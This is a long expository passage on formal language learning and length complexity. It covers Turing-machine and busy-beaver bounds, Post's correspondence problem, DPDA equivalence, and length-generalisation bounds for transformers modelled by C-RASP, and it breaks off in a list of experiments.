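Chen and colleagues relax finite identification by giving the learner a number c that is at least the size of the target's smallest description. They prove that a program can then succeed for every target exactly when the length complexity has a computable bound, and so exactly when equivalence is decidable. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, set out such a learner in four steps, which amount to the following:

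1. Receive the size limit c.
2. Calculate a length N that is at least the length complexity at c.
3. Receive all words of the target language of length at most N. Because the list is complete, any other word up to that length is outside the language.
4. Return a description of size at most c that agrees with the sample.

For example, a device with three bits of memory has at most eight states. If it reads a fixed alphabet and answers yes or no according to its state, its answers on all words of up to 14 letters are enough to identify its language.

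Conversely, we can calculate a bound for c from a learning program that finitely identifies every target when given a size limit. For each description of size at most c, we label longer and longer samples with the description, give them to the learner with the limit c, and note the length at which it first answers. The largest of these lengths is a bound. If two descriptions of size at most c agreed on all words up to this length, the learner would receive the same samples for both and give the same answer. That answer must be right for both, so the descriptions would be equivalent.

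For any single c, only finitely many languages have descriptions of size at most c, and de Jongh and Vargas Sandoval prove that every finite collection of languages is finitely identifiable from labelled words. For each language, it is enough to choose, for each other language in the collection, one word that distinguishes the two. This applies even to context-free grammars of size at most c. But choosing the words requires knowing which descriptions define different languages, so for context-free grammars no single program can choose them for every c.

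The limit on the number of states must be at least the number the target needs. Suppose the target is the language that rejects only the word of three a's, which needs five states, and the learner receives a limit of four. Once the sample reaches length 6, the learner returns machine A as its final answer, although A's language differs from the target at length 7. A limit that is too high is safe, but for DFAs each unnecessary state adds two letters to the word length the sample must reach.

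Size limits also help with descriptions that don't always halt, though they no longer tell a learner when to stop. Freivalds, Smith and colleagues state in the abstract of *Learning small programs with additional information* that an upper bound on the size of some program for the target function is enough to learn a program for it. There are finitely many programs within the bound, and a learner can discard each one that returns a wrong value. The programs that are never discarded may run forever on some inputs, but they never return a wrong value, and at least one of them is correct. Running them all side by side and taking the first answer therefore computes the target function. The learner reaches this set of programs only in the limit, because a program that is still running may yet return a wrong value.

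## Descriptions for which no length bound can be computed

A computable bound on training length exists exactly when equivalence is decidable, which depends on how the languages are encoded. Even for regular languages as simple as "all words" and "all words shorter than t", there can be no such bound if the descriptions are programs that leave t implicit. No computable bound exists for an artificial encoding built on Turing machines, or for context-free grammars, which define the syntax of most programming languages.

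### Regular languages described by Turing machines

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer program. It has finitely many states and an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step it reads one cell, and its table gives the symbol to write there, whether to move one cell left or right, and the next state. A table entry can also make the machine halt. On a blank tape, every cell holds 0.

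Let a machine M describe the set of all words x such that M, started on a blank tape, does not halt within |x| steps, where |x| is the length of x. If M never halts, it describes all words. If M halts after exactly t steps, it describes the words of length less than t. The language is regular in either case. Membership is easy to check by running M for |x| steps.

For example, machine H has two states, A and B, and starts in A.

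| Step | State | Symbol read | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | write 1, move right, go to B |
| 2 | B | 0 | write 1, move left, go to A |
| 3 | A | 1 | write 1, move left, go to B |
| 4 | B | 0 | write 1, move left, go to A |
| 5 | A | 0 | write 1, move right, go to B |
| 6 | B | 1 | write 1, move right, halt |

H halts after six steps, so it describes the words of at most five letters. If the entry for state B and symbol 1 sends the machine to A instead of halting it, no halting entry is left, so the new machine describes all words. The two tables differ in one entry, and their languages first differ on words of six letters.

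A program that could decide equivalence under this encoding would solve the halting problem. A one-state machine that moves right forever describes all words, so M is equivalent to it exactly when M never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every M, whether M halts.

### Busy beaver numbers as sample lengths

The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine with the tape symbols 0 and 1 takes on a blank tape before halting. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no program can compute.

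S(n) is also the length complexity for machines with at most n states. If two machines describe different languages, at least one of them halts. Suppose the first halt occurs after t steps. Then t is at most S(n), and the two languages agree on all words shorter than t and disagree on every word of length t. The bound is exact because a machine that halts after S(n) steps and a machine that never halts agree on all words shorter than S(n).

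The values for two, three and four states are 6, 21 and 107, and machine H reaches the first. For five states the value is 47,176,870. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* using Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. There are about 63 trillion five-state tables, but most behave like others, so the proof had to settle only whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Under the encoding above, this decided whether each of these machines describes all words. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, another proof checker, and the translation was complete by the end of that month, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

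In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Running machines and recording the longest run that halted therefore gave the right number 35 years before anyone could prove that no five-state machine that halts runs longer.

The value for six states is unknown. Milton Green's record of 1964 was 436 steps, and by 2010 the record was above 10^36,534. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a machine that runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The notation 10↑↑k stands for a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10^10. The new bound is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a tower of eight tens. It is physically impossible to write such a number out in ordinary notation (Quanta Magazine, *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That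 Overwhelm Ordinary Math*, 2025).

BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 six-state machines as undecided on 30 October 2026, counting machines that behave alike only once. One of them, Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly adds to the current number half its value, rounded down. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so Antihydra almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved it. Its table fits on one line and its language is certainly regular, but nobody knows whether that language contains every word.

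S(n) eventually exceeds every computable function. Let g be any computable function that never decreases. A machine can write the number n on its tape using n states, and a fixed number K of further states is enough to double n, calculate g(2n) and count up to the result. This machine has n + K states and halts after more than g(2n) steps. If n ≥ K, then 2n ≥ n + K, so S(n + K) > g(2n) ≥ g(n + K). Therefore S(m) > g(m) for every m ≥ 2K.

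### The same languages under other encodings

A DFA for the words shorter than t needs t + 1 states, one for each length below t plus a rejecting sink. A DFA for all words needs one state. By the m + n − 2 bound, the two differ on some word of length at most t, and the shortest such word has length exactly t. The difficulty is therefore in converting the Turing machine to a DFA. No program can do this for every machine, because the minimised DFA has a single state exactly when the machine never halts, so the program would solve the halting problem.

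Another option is to write t as a binary number and let 0 stand for "all words". Equivalence is then trivial to decide, since two descriptions without leading zeros are equivalent only if they are identical. The table gives the length complexity of this family of languages under the three encodings, with size measured in states for the machines and in digits for the binary numbers.

| Maximum size | DFA | Binary number | Turing machine |
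|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 107 |
| 5 | 4 | 31 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 5 | 63 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 |

The DFA column grows by one per state, well within the general bound of 2n − 2. The binary column roughly doubles with each added digit. No formula or program can compute the last column.

A learner still succeeds in the limit under all three encodings. It guesses "all words" until a complete sample contains a rejected word, then switches to "all words shorter than t", where t is the length of the shortest rejected word. Under the Turing machine encoding, however, it cannot compute when "all words" has become a safe guess. Suppose the target is the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. For every complete sample up to length 47,176,869, the minimum-complexity learner wrongly returns a one-state machine that never halts. Someone who knows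 S(5) and knows that the target has at most five states can stop at length 47,176,870, but nobody knows the corresponding length for seven states.

### Linear context-free grammars

A context-free grammar is a finite set of rules, each of which replaces a variable with a sequence of letters and variables. Variables are extra symbols outside the alphabet, and one of them is the start variable. A word is in the grammar's language if some series of replacements turns the start variable into that word. A grammar is linear if no rule introduces more than one variable, so there is never more than one variable left to replace.

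The two rules S → 0S0 and S → 1 form a linear grammar. Starting from S, they give 0S0, then 00S00, then 00100. The grammar describes the words made of some number of 0s, a 1 and the same number of 0s. Rabin and Scott showed that no DFA recognizes this language. A linear grammar can add letters on both sides of the variable at once, which here keeps the two counts equal.

Even for linear grammars, no length bound can be computed. Chen and colleagues derived this from a 1974 result by Brenda Baker and Ronald Book that equivalence of linear grammars is undecidable. Equivalence remains undecidable when a linear grammar is compared with the one-state DFA that accepts every string, which can be proved using a puzzle that Emil Post introduced in 1946.

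### Post's correspondence problem

The puzzle consists of a numbered list of pairs, each with a top word and a bottom word. A solution is a non-empty sequence of these pairs, with repetition allowed, in which the top words joined in order spell the same text as the bottom words. For the three pairs (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11), with the top word given first, the shortest solution is pairs 1, 3, 2, 3.

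| Pairs so far | Top | Bottom | Bottom is ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 01 |
| 1, 3 | 1011 | 10111 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 101110 | 1011100 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2, 3 | 101110011 | 101110011 | nothing |

Any solution has to begin with pair 1, because in each of the other two pairs the two words start with different digits. Pair 3 must come next, because it is the only pair whose top word starts with the missing 0.

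No algorithm can decide for every list of pairs whether a solution exists. The proof turns any Turing machine into a list of pairs whose only possible matches spell out the machine's run, snapshot by snapshot. The bottom text stays one snapshot ahead of the top. Some pairs copy the unchanged cells, and others apply the machine's transition table at the cell it is reading. Further pairs let the top catch up, but they fit only once a snapshot shows that the machine has halted. A solution therefore exists exactly when the machine halts.

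To turn the puzzle into a question about grammars, we write a proposed solution as a single word. The letters a, b and c stand for pairs 1, 2 and 3. The word lists the chosen pairs in reverse order, then a separator #, then the digits. The solution above becomes `cbca#101110011`, which has four index letters, one separator and nine digits, for a total length of 14.

A linear grammar can produce every word that is not a solution written in this way. Its start variable leads to one of three variables:

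- T produces words whose digits differ from the text that the top words spell. The rules T → aT1, T → bT10 and T → cT011 add an index letter on the left and its top word on the right. At some point the grammar has to make a mistake. It can add wrong digits or too few digits for an index letter, or leave digits over after the last index letter. After the mistake, anything of the right form can follow.
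- B does the same with the bottom words, starting from B → aB101, B → bB00 and B → cB11.
- M produces all words that don't have the form of index letters, a separator and digits. These words form a regular language, so linear rules are enough.

A word has none of these faults exactly when its digits match both the top and bottom texts, and such a word encodes a solution. The grammar therefore describes all words exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An algorithm that could tell whether a linear grammar defines the same language as the one-state DFA that accepts every word would decide Post's correspondence problem.

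The three pairs above have a solution, so the grammar misses some words. The shortest is `cbca#101110011`. This is the shortest because the top and bottom texts of a solution have the same length only if pair 3 appears twice as often as pair 1, and every other combination that meets this condition gives a longer word or fails to match. There are 94,036,996,915 words of length at most 14 over the six symbols a, b, c, #, 0 and 1, and the grammar produces all of them but one. Random testing would almost certainly not find the missing word, although the grammar takes only a few lines.

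When the pairs are built from a Turing machine, the solution contains the machine's whole run, so the shortest missing word has more letters than the run has steps. Writing the indices as blocks of 0s and 1s keeps the alphabet fixed however many pairs there are. A program can compute in advance the size of the grammar for an n-state machine, and the length complexity at that size is greater than the busy beaver number S(n). Since S(n) eventually exceeds any given computable function, so does the length complexity of linear grammars.

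### How much shorter a grammar can be than a DFA

A grammar whose language is regular has an equivalent DFA, to which the bound of 2n − 2 applies. In 1971, however, Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer proved that no computable function of the grammar's size bounds the size of this DFA, even when the language is finite. Salomaa, Salomaa and Smith (2023), in *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata*, count this as the earliest example of a non-recursive trade-off, meaning that no computable function bounds the growth in size from one kind of description to the other.

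*On the Sizes of DPDAs, PDAs, LBAs* (Beigel and Gasarch, 2015) gives a short argument for results of this kind. It uses a lemma by Juris Hartmanis, which builds from any Turing machine a small description of all words except the complete record of its halting run. If the machine never halts, the description defines the set of all words, and the smallest DFA has one state. If it halts and the record w has ℓ letters, the smallest DFA has ℓ + 2 states: one for each prefix of w, including the empty word and w itself, and one for all words that are not prefixes of w.

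Suppose that a computable function f bounded the DFA's size in terms of the grammar's size. To decide whether a machine halts, we could build the grammar, compute f of its size and run the machine for that many steps. If the machine halts, it does so within that many steps, because the record of a longer run would need a DFA with more states than f allows. The halting problem is undecidable, so no such f exists.

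In one sense, the size of the DFA is even harder to compute than the length complexity. With an oracle that correctly answers every question of the form "does this program halt?", a program could calculate the length complexity of grammars exactly, since two grammars define different languages if and only if the word-by-word search for a difference halts. The oracle isn't enough for DFA size. Gasarch and Beigel proved that any function bounding the growth in size from grammar to DFA would let a program decide which Turing machines halt on infinitely many inputs, as Computational Complexity's *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026) recounts, and that question is undecidable even with the oracle. One reason is that the search for a matching DFA never ends if the grammar's language is not regular.

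### Deterministic pushdown automata

Equivalence can be decidable even for some descriptions that go beyond finite automata. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, an unlimited memory that can add or remove symbols only at the top. Pushdown automata and context-free grammars describe the same languages. A deterministic pushdown automaton, or DPDA, never has more than one possible move. A DPDA can recognize the words with equal numbers of 0s on either side of a 1 by adding a symbol to the stack for each 0 before the 1 and removing one for each 0 after it.

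Decidability of DPDA equivalence was an open problem from the 1960s until the late 1990s, when Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence is decidable. His procedure searches in parallel for a distinguishing word and for a finite proof of equivalence, and one of the searches always succeeds. The proof gives no estimate of the running time, but any equivalence test that always halts is enough to compute a length bound.

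Colin Stirling later found a procedure for deciding DPDA equivalence with a computable bound on its running time. *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars* (2010) simplified the argument by treating a DPDA's configurations as terms that rules rewrite. The known bound on running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the size of the automata, and the bound on the length of distinguishing words is also a tower. A tower of just five 2s has 19,729 digits. The best known lower bound is only that the problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in polynomial time, and *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018) concludes that its true complexity "remains far from clear".

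By the theorem, a complete sample up to some computable length identifies the target for a DPDA with 20 states, but nobody could write down such a sample. The length bound may be partly due to weak proofs, but some long words are unavoidable. A DPDA with stack symbols A₀ to Aₙ can start with Aₙ on its stack, replace each Aₖ with k ≥ 1 by two copies of Aₖ₋₁ without reading a letter, and remove A₀ each time it reads an a. It reads exactly 2ⁿ letters before these symbols run out. If it accepts only then, just one word distinguishes it from an automaton that accepts nothing, and for n = 20 that word has 1,048,576 letters.

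When both DPDAs describe regular languages, the bound is much smaller. Richard Stearns proved in 1967 that a DPDA of size n with a regular language has an equivalent DFA with at most about n^(n^(n^O(n))) states, where size counts states and stack symbols. Leslie Valiant lowered this to 2^(2^O(n)), which matches a lower bound by Meyer and Fischer. By the m + n − 2 bound for DFAs, two inequivalent DPDAs of this kind differ on a word of at most doubly exponential length. With a constant of 1 in the O(n), Valiant's bound is more than 4 billion states at size 5 and 2^1,024 at size 10. This bound is computable, but no computable bound exists for Turing machines, even when their languages are regular.

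Restricting the use of the stack makes comparison easier. If a DPDA has only one state and reads a letter at every move, equivalence is decidable in polynomial time. If it switches between adding and removing symbols at most a fixed number of times, then whenever two such DPDAs differ, there is evidence of the difference that a program can check in polynomial time. Linear grammars correspond to pushdown automata that switch at most once but may have several possible moves, so the undecidability comes from nondeterminism and not from how the stack is used. The choice between T and B in the grammar for Post's problem is nondeterministic, because a deterministic machine can't tell in advance which of the two texts will contain the fault.

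Determinism makes equivalence decidable for pushdown automata, but many related questions stay undecidable. Given an instance of the Post correspondence problem, one DPDA can accept the words whose digits match the top text, and another those whose digits match the bottom text. A word that both accept encodes a solution, so no algorithm can decide whether two DPDAs have a word in common. Containment is undecidable too, because any DPDA can be replaced with one that accepts exactly the words it rejects, and two DPDAs have no word in common exactly when the second rejects every word the first accepts.

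*Language Generation* (2025) considers a learner that sees only words from a target language, which is one of a finite family, and has to produce new words from that language. While several languages in the family still fit the examples, the learner can be sure of a new word only if all of them contain it. The number of examples it needs therefore depends on what the languages have in common. No program can compute this number for context-free languages in general, even when they are described by deterministic pushdown automata. For regular languages, the number is at worst doubly exponential in the size of the family.

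## Length bounds for transformers and the programs that model them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, describes a language if it answers yes or no on every word. There is an exponential length bound for transformers that round numbers at every step, but no program can compute a bound for transformers that keep the sums inside attention exact, even those with two layers.

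A transformer turns each letter of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position in two steps. First, attention takes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions up to and including that one, with weights that depend on those vectors. A layer can compute several such averages in parallel, each with its own "head". Then a fixed function transforms the result. After the last layer, the vector at the last position gives the answer.

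Length generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs longer than those in the training data. It often fails, and a bigger model doesn't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did generalise to 60-digit ones.

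### Counting programs

C-RASP is a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024 as a model of what transformers compute. Each line of a program assigns a number or a truth value to every position in the word. A line can test which letter is at the position, combine earlier truth values with "and", "or" and "not", or count the positions up to the current one at which an earlier line is true. It can also add, subtract and compare counts and constants. The program accepts the word if its last line is true at the last position.

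The program below accepts correctly nested brackets, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one. It is condensed from one in Yang and colleagues' conference slides. The columns on the right show its values on the word abba.

| Line | Definition | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | number of a's so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | number of b's so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V | A < B | no | no | yes | no |
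| W | number of positions so far where V is true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | W = 0 and A = B | no | yes | no | no |

The word has as many a's as b's, but the program rejects it because the third letter closes a bracket that was never opened. The program has two layers because W counts the positions where a comparison of other counts is true. Its language isn't regular.

Attention can count because an average with equal weights can give the share of a's among the letters so far, and comparing shares is the same as comparing counts. Yang and two colleagues proved in 2025 that C-RASP programs define exactly the same languages as transformers that round their vectors to a fixed number of bits but keep the sums inside attention exact. The conversion preserves the number of layers.

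C-RASP also predicts on which tasks transformers generalise to longer inputs. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) considers an idealised learner that chooses, for each maximum length n, the simplest transformer that is correct on all words up to length n/2. If the target language has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is also correct on all words up to length n for all large enough n. The theorem gives no bound on how large n must be.

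*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test for whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers trained on languages with such a program stayed accurate on words much longer than those in training, while accuracy on the other languages collapsed just beyond the training length.

Machine A from the first section, which rejects every fourth length, defines a language with no C-RASP program. Over the one-letter alphabet {a}, the number of a's so far is just the position i. A comparison between i and constants changes its truth value only finitely often as i grows. Any count of such positions therefore ends up either constant or growing by one with each letter, so comparisons in later lines also settle. A program gives the same answer on all long enough words, but machine A's answer never stops changing.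 (Some versions of C-RASP can also test the remainder of a position when divided by a fixed number, and those can define A's language.)

### One layer, and a restricted second layer

Chen and colleagues proved the first length bounds for C-RASP. Their one-layer programs read words over {0, 1} and accept if a·r − b·n > d, where r is the number of 1s and n is the length of the word. The constants a, b and d are integers between −T and T, and a is positive. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, the program accepts words with more 1s than 0s. Complete samples up to length O(T²) are enough to identify any program in this class.

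A short calculation for the main case shows where T² comes from. At length n, a program accepts the words with more than (bn + d)/a ones. Take a second program with constants a′, b′ and d′, and suppose that b/a and b′/a′ are different fractions between 0 and 1. The two thresholds differ by the absolute value of

(n(ba′ − b′a) + (da′ − d′a)) / (aa′).

Since ba′ − b′a is a nonzero integer, the first term has absolute value at least n. The second has absolute value at most 2T², and the denominator is at most T². At length 3T² the thresholds are therefore at least 1 apart, so some integer lies above one threshold but not above the other. A word with that number of 1s distinguishes the programs.

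The two-layer class has K heads, each with a fraction between 0 and 1. A head is on at a position if the share of 1s so far exceeds the head's fraction. For each head, the program multiplies the number of positions where the head is on by a whole-number weight. It accepts if the sum of these products exceeds z·n for a constant z. Chen and colleagues proved that samples up to length O(T^O(K)) are enough for constants up to T.

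Their proof represents a word as a path that moves one step right for each letter and also one step up if the letter is 1. A head is on wherever the path is above a certain straight line through the starting point. The program's answer depends only on the share of the path that lies above each line. A word distinguishes two programs when the shares for its path satisfy one program's inequality but not the other's.

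The shares that paths can achieve form a finite union of polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. The constants defining these regions are all small whole numbers or fractions with small denominators. So if some path distinguishes the programs, the region of distinguishing shares can't be arbitrarily thin, and a word of length T^O(K) is long enough for its shares to fall inside it. Chen and colleagues proved no lower bound for this class, but they suspect that one of about T^K holds when K is at most about log T.

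### Two layers without restrictions

Yang and colleagues proved that no computable length bound exists for two-layer C-RASP in general. Their proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, such as 2y = 6 or x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴. In his tenth problem, posed in 1900, David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists.

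The reduction turns an equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some word exactly when the equation has a solution. It first splits the equation into a system of smaller ones of the form x = c, x + y = z or x·y = z, where the variables are non-negative integers. Each variable's value is the number of times its letter occurs in the word. For x = c, the program checks that the word has exactly c x's. For x + y = z, it checks that the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's.

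Multiplication is harder because C-RASP can't multiply two counts. The word therefore repeats a block of x letters y times. With capital letters as two extra symbols, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes

`xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`

without the spaces, which makes 20 letters: two x's, three y's and six z's, plus six Z's and three Y's. The program accepts a word if all of these conditions are true:

- At every position, the number of y's so far equals the number of Y's or exceeds it by one. At the end the two are equal. This makes y and Y alternate.
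- No y or z comes before an x.
- A z occurs only where the numbers of y's and Y's so far are equal, and a Z only where there is one more y.
- At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's.
- At every Y, and at the end of the word, there are as many z's as Z's.

The fourth condition requires two new z's before each y, and the fifth requires two Z's to cancel them before the next block starts. The published formula omits the check at the end of the word. Without that check, the program would also accept the word above with one more z at the end, which would wrongly treat 2 × 3 as 7.

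To encode a whole system, the word lists a solution for each equation, with the separator $ between them. The equation 2y = 6 becomes x = 2, x·y = z and z = 6, and its word has 30 letters:

`xx$xxzzyZZYzzyZZYzzyZZY$zzzzzz`

The conditions for each block count only the letters in that block, which the program recognises by the number of $ signs before them. These conditions allow a variable to have different values in different blocks, so the program also checks that each variable occurs equally often in every block whose equation contains it. Here x occurs twice in each of the first two blocks, and z occurs six times in each of the last two.

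The published formula joins the checks for different variables with "or", but the argument works only with "and", because all the checks must succeed together. For 2y = 7, which has no solution, the "or" version would accept the word above with a seventh z in its last block because x still matches, while the "and" version accepts nothing.

Even when a solution exists, the shortest accepted word can be extremely long. Yang and colleagues' slides give the example x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴, whose smallest solution in positive whole numbers is 95,800, 217,519, 414,560 and 422,481. Extra equations such as x = u + 1 can rule out the much smaller solutions that contain zeros. If the program includes these equations and a variable for w⁴, the shortest word it accepts has more than 3 × 10²² letters.

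An algorithm that could decide whether a C-RASP program is equivalent to one that accepts nothing would therefore decide which Diophantine equations have solutions. No such algorithm exists, so equivalence is undecidable for C-RASP. Chen and colleagues' theorem then implies that no computable function bounds the length complexity.

Every C-RASP program has a two-layer counterpart that accepts at least one word if and only if the original does. The counterpart uses a larger alphabet, in which each letter carries marks showing which of the original's inner formulas are true at its position. It then only has to check that the marks are correct.

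The result also holds for two-layer transformers with exact sums inside attention, because the programs and these transformers can be converted into each other. Marco Sälzer and colleagues had already proved undecidability for other kinds of transformer, but Yang and colleagues point out that C-RASP is more restricted than those transformers, which makes their own result stronger.

### Why these bounds do not contradict one another

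Chen and colleagues' two-layer class is much smaller than two-layer C-RASP. Each head can only compare a share of 1s with a fixed fraction. It can't use a constant, as in "at most four more a's than b's", and the program can't combine two tests with "and". Yang and colleagues proved that no program in the class defines the language of correctly nested brackets of depth at most k, for any k. Two-layer C-RASP can define it with the program above plus a line requiring A − B to be at most k.

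Every program in the class accepts a word made only of 1s, because every head is on at every position of such a word and Chen and colleagues require the weights to add up to more than z. So no program in the class defines the empty language, and the reduction, where the question is whether a program accepts anything, can't be carried out there.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, also proved a bound for two-layer transformers, but with infinite-precision arithmetic and approximate agreement instead of equality. If the outputs of two transformers differ by at most ε on every word up to length N, then they differ by at most a constant times ε on every longer word.

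The proof uses a long word to build a word of length at most N on which both transformers behave almost as they do on the long one. Choosing letters at random in stretches gives the short word nearly the same letter frequencies and the same local patterns. If the transformers agree on the short word, they must nearly agree on the long one.

The bound on N is a power of C/ε, where C grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. The exponent is at least 3 and increases as the gap between the strongest and next strongest preferences for nearby positions narrows. For one-layer transformers with finite precision, the bound is the larger of two numbers: one exponential in the number of bits divided by a similar gap, and the other polynomial in 1/ε, the number of letters, the size of the weights and two properties of how the transformer represents position.

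Yang and colleagues think the two results are compatible, probably because Izzo and colleagues require the function applied at each position to be continuous with a limited slope. Two words of a million letters, one with equal numbers of a's and b's and the other with two more a's than b's, differ in their share of a's by one millionth. A function with a limited slope gives almost the same output for both, so it can't accept one and reject the other. The reduction from Diophantine equations depends on such exact tests. All known translations from C-RASP to transformers use a step with a sudden jump, such as rounding, but Yang and colleagues haven't proved that such a jump is necessary.

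Izzo and colleagues tested their predictions by training small transformers on synthetic tasks. In one task, the target was the average of every pth letter. As the test words got longer, the error levelled off, at a lower value for longer training words and a higher value for larger p. In another task, two-layer transformers predicted the next letter from what had followed earlier occurrences of the last k letters. The pattern was the same, with k and the alphabet size in place of p. Izzo and colleagues leave transformers with more than two layers as an open problem.

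### Rounding inside attention

A transformer that also rounds the attention weights is weaker. If it spreads its attention evenly over many positions, each weight becomes so small that it rounds to zero. Only a limited number of positions can therefore contribute to the average, so the transformer can count only up to a fixed limit.

Yang and colleagues model fixed-precision transformers with the positive fragment of C-RASP, in which all coefficients and constants are at least 0. This fragment allows formulas such as "at least five a's so far" but not "as many a's as b's", which compares one growing count with another. The positive fragment and fixed-precision transformers define the same languages, all of which are regular.

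These transformers recognize only some of the regular languages, however. They can only track facts about the past that stay true once they become true, such as "there has been an a, and a b some time after it". We can therefore track these facts with a DFA whose only loops are arrows from a state to itself. This means the transformers can't recognize the language of words with no two b's in a row, from the first section. After enough repetitions of ab, the DFA must reach a state that both a and b leave unchanged. From then on, its state is the same whether the letter before the latest b was an a or a b.

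The length complexity of the positive fragment is exponential in the size of the program. The program "exactly n letters a" over the alphabet {a}, with n written in binary, gives the lower bound. It accepts only the word of n a's, so a program that accepts nothing agrees with it on every shorter word. Its size is the number of binary digits in n plus a few symbols, and each extra digit roughly doubles the largest possible n. With 20 digits, n can be 1,048,575, so a learner needs words of more than a million letters to identify a program of about 25 symbols.

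The proof of the upper bound has three steps. First, for programs P and Q, "P or Q, but not both" is also a program in the positive fragment, and it accepts exactly the words that distinguish them. Second, one can rewrite this program so that it no longer counts. For example, "at least three a's" becomes "there is an a, with an a before it, and another a before that". A number with p binary digits can need about 2^p such steps, so the rewritten formula can be exponentially larger. Third, if a formula without counting accepts any word, it accepts one whose length is polynomial in the formula's size. The shortest distinguishing word is therefore at most exponentially long.

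Yang and colleagues proved the same kind of bound for the transformers themselves, exponential in the number of bits, the size of the vectors and the number of layers. Chen and colleagues' quadratic bound for one layer is consistent with an exponential one because they measure a program by the value of its largest constant, T. A constant with p bits can be as large as 2^p, so T² can be exponential in the number of bits.

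Equivalence is also decidable for transformers with unique hard attention, in which each head attends to a single position instead of averaging. Bergsträßer et al. (2026) proved in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Such a transformer can be converted into an at most exponentially larger formula of temporal logic, which describes the order of events in a word. The formulas for two transformers can be combined into one that describes the words on which they disagree, and an NFA for this formula can be exponentially larger again. Since the shortest word an NFA accepts has fewer letters than the NFA has states, the shortest word that distinguishes two transformers is at most doubly exponentially long.

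### More training words or longer ones

The bounds so far assume complete samples, but the number of words up to length N is exponential in N, so real training data contains only a small fraction of them. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) studied how many random words a learner needs and how long they must be. Their transformers can have any number of layers and round at every step. A "teacher" transformer labels the training words, and a "student", which may be larger, has to match the labels.

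The main tool is a difference automaton, a DFA that reads a word and moves to a special state as soon as the two transformers' outputs differ. Like the DFAs above, it has no loops except from a state to itself. If a word leads to the special state, deleting every letter that leaves the state unchanged gives a word that also leads there. The resulting word has at most as many letters as there are states in the automaton's longest chain of different states. Therefore, if the two transformers agree on all words up to that length, they agree on every word.

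The longest chain of state changes can be much shorter than the number of states. For example, the language of words that contain every letter of a 15-letter alphabet has a minimal DFA with 32,768 states, one for each possible set of letters seen so far, but a word can change the state at most 15 times. If two different languages both have loop-free DFAs with chains of at most 15 changes, they differ on some word of at most 30 letters. The general bound for two DFAs with 32,768 states each is 65,534 letters.

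Henry and colleagues give two bounds on the longest chain, and the threshold C is the smaller one. The first grows linearly with the number of layers and exponentially with the size of each head's vectors. The second depends only on the student's number of layers, the alphabet size and a constant for the precision.

Random words of length C are rarely enough, because few of them go through a chain of C changes. In any state that can still change, at least one letter changes it, so a random letter does so with probability at least 1/s, where s is the alphabet size. A random word of length K therefore makes C changes, or first reaches a state that can't change, with at least the probability of C or more successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. The number of training words required by Henry and colleagues' bound is inversely proportional to the chance that a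 random word does this.

The table shows the results for two letters and C = 10. The last two columns are multiples of the number of words that would be needed if every word were informative.

| Word length K | Chance of 10 or more successes | Words required | Total letters required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 52 | 622 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 | 34 |
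| 25 | 0.885 | 1.13 | 28 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1.0 | 40 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of words needed by a factor of about 600. Beyond 25 letters, the total rises again, because nearly all words are already informative and extra letters add nothing. Below C, the bound gives no guarantee for any number of words. Henry and colleagues proved that for some tasks the error decreases no faster than this, up to a constant factor.

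The guarantee limits the student's error rate on random words of any greater length, but the student can still be wrong on rare words.

The experiments used three families of tasks:

- detecting whether a word has at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's, for k from 4 to 7
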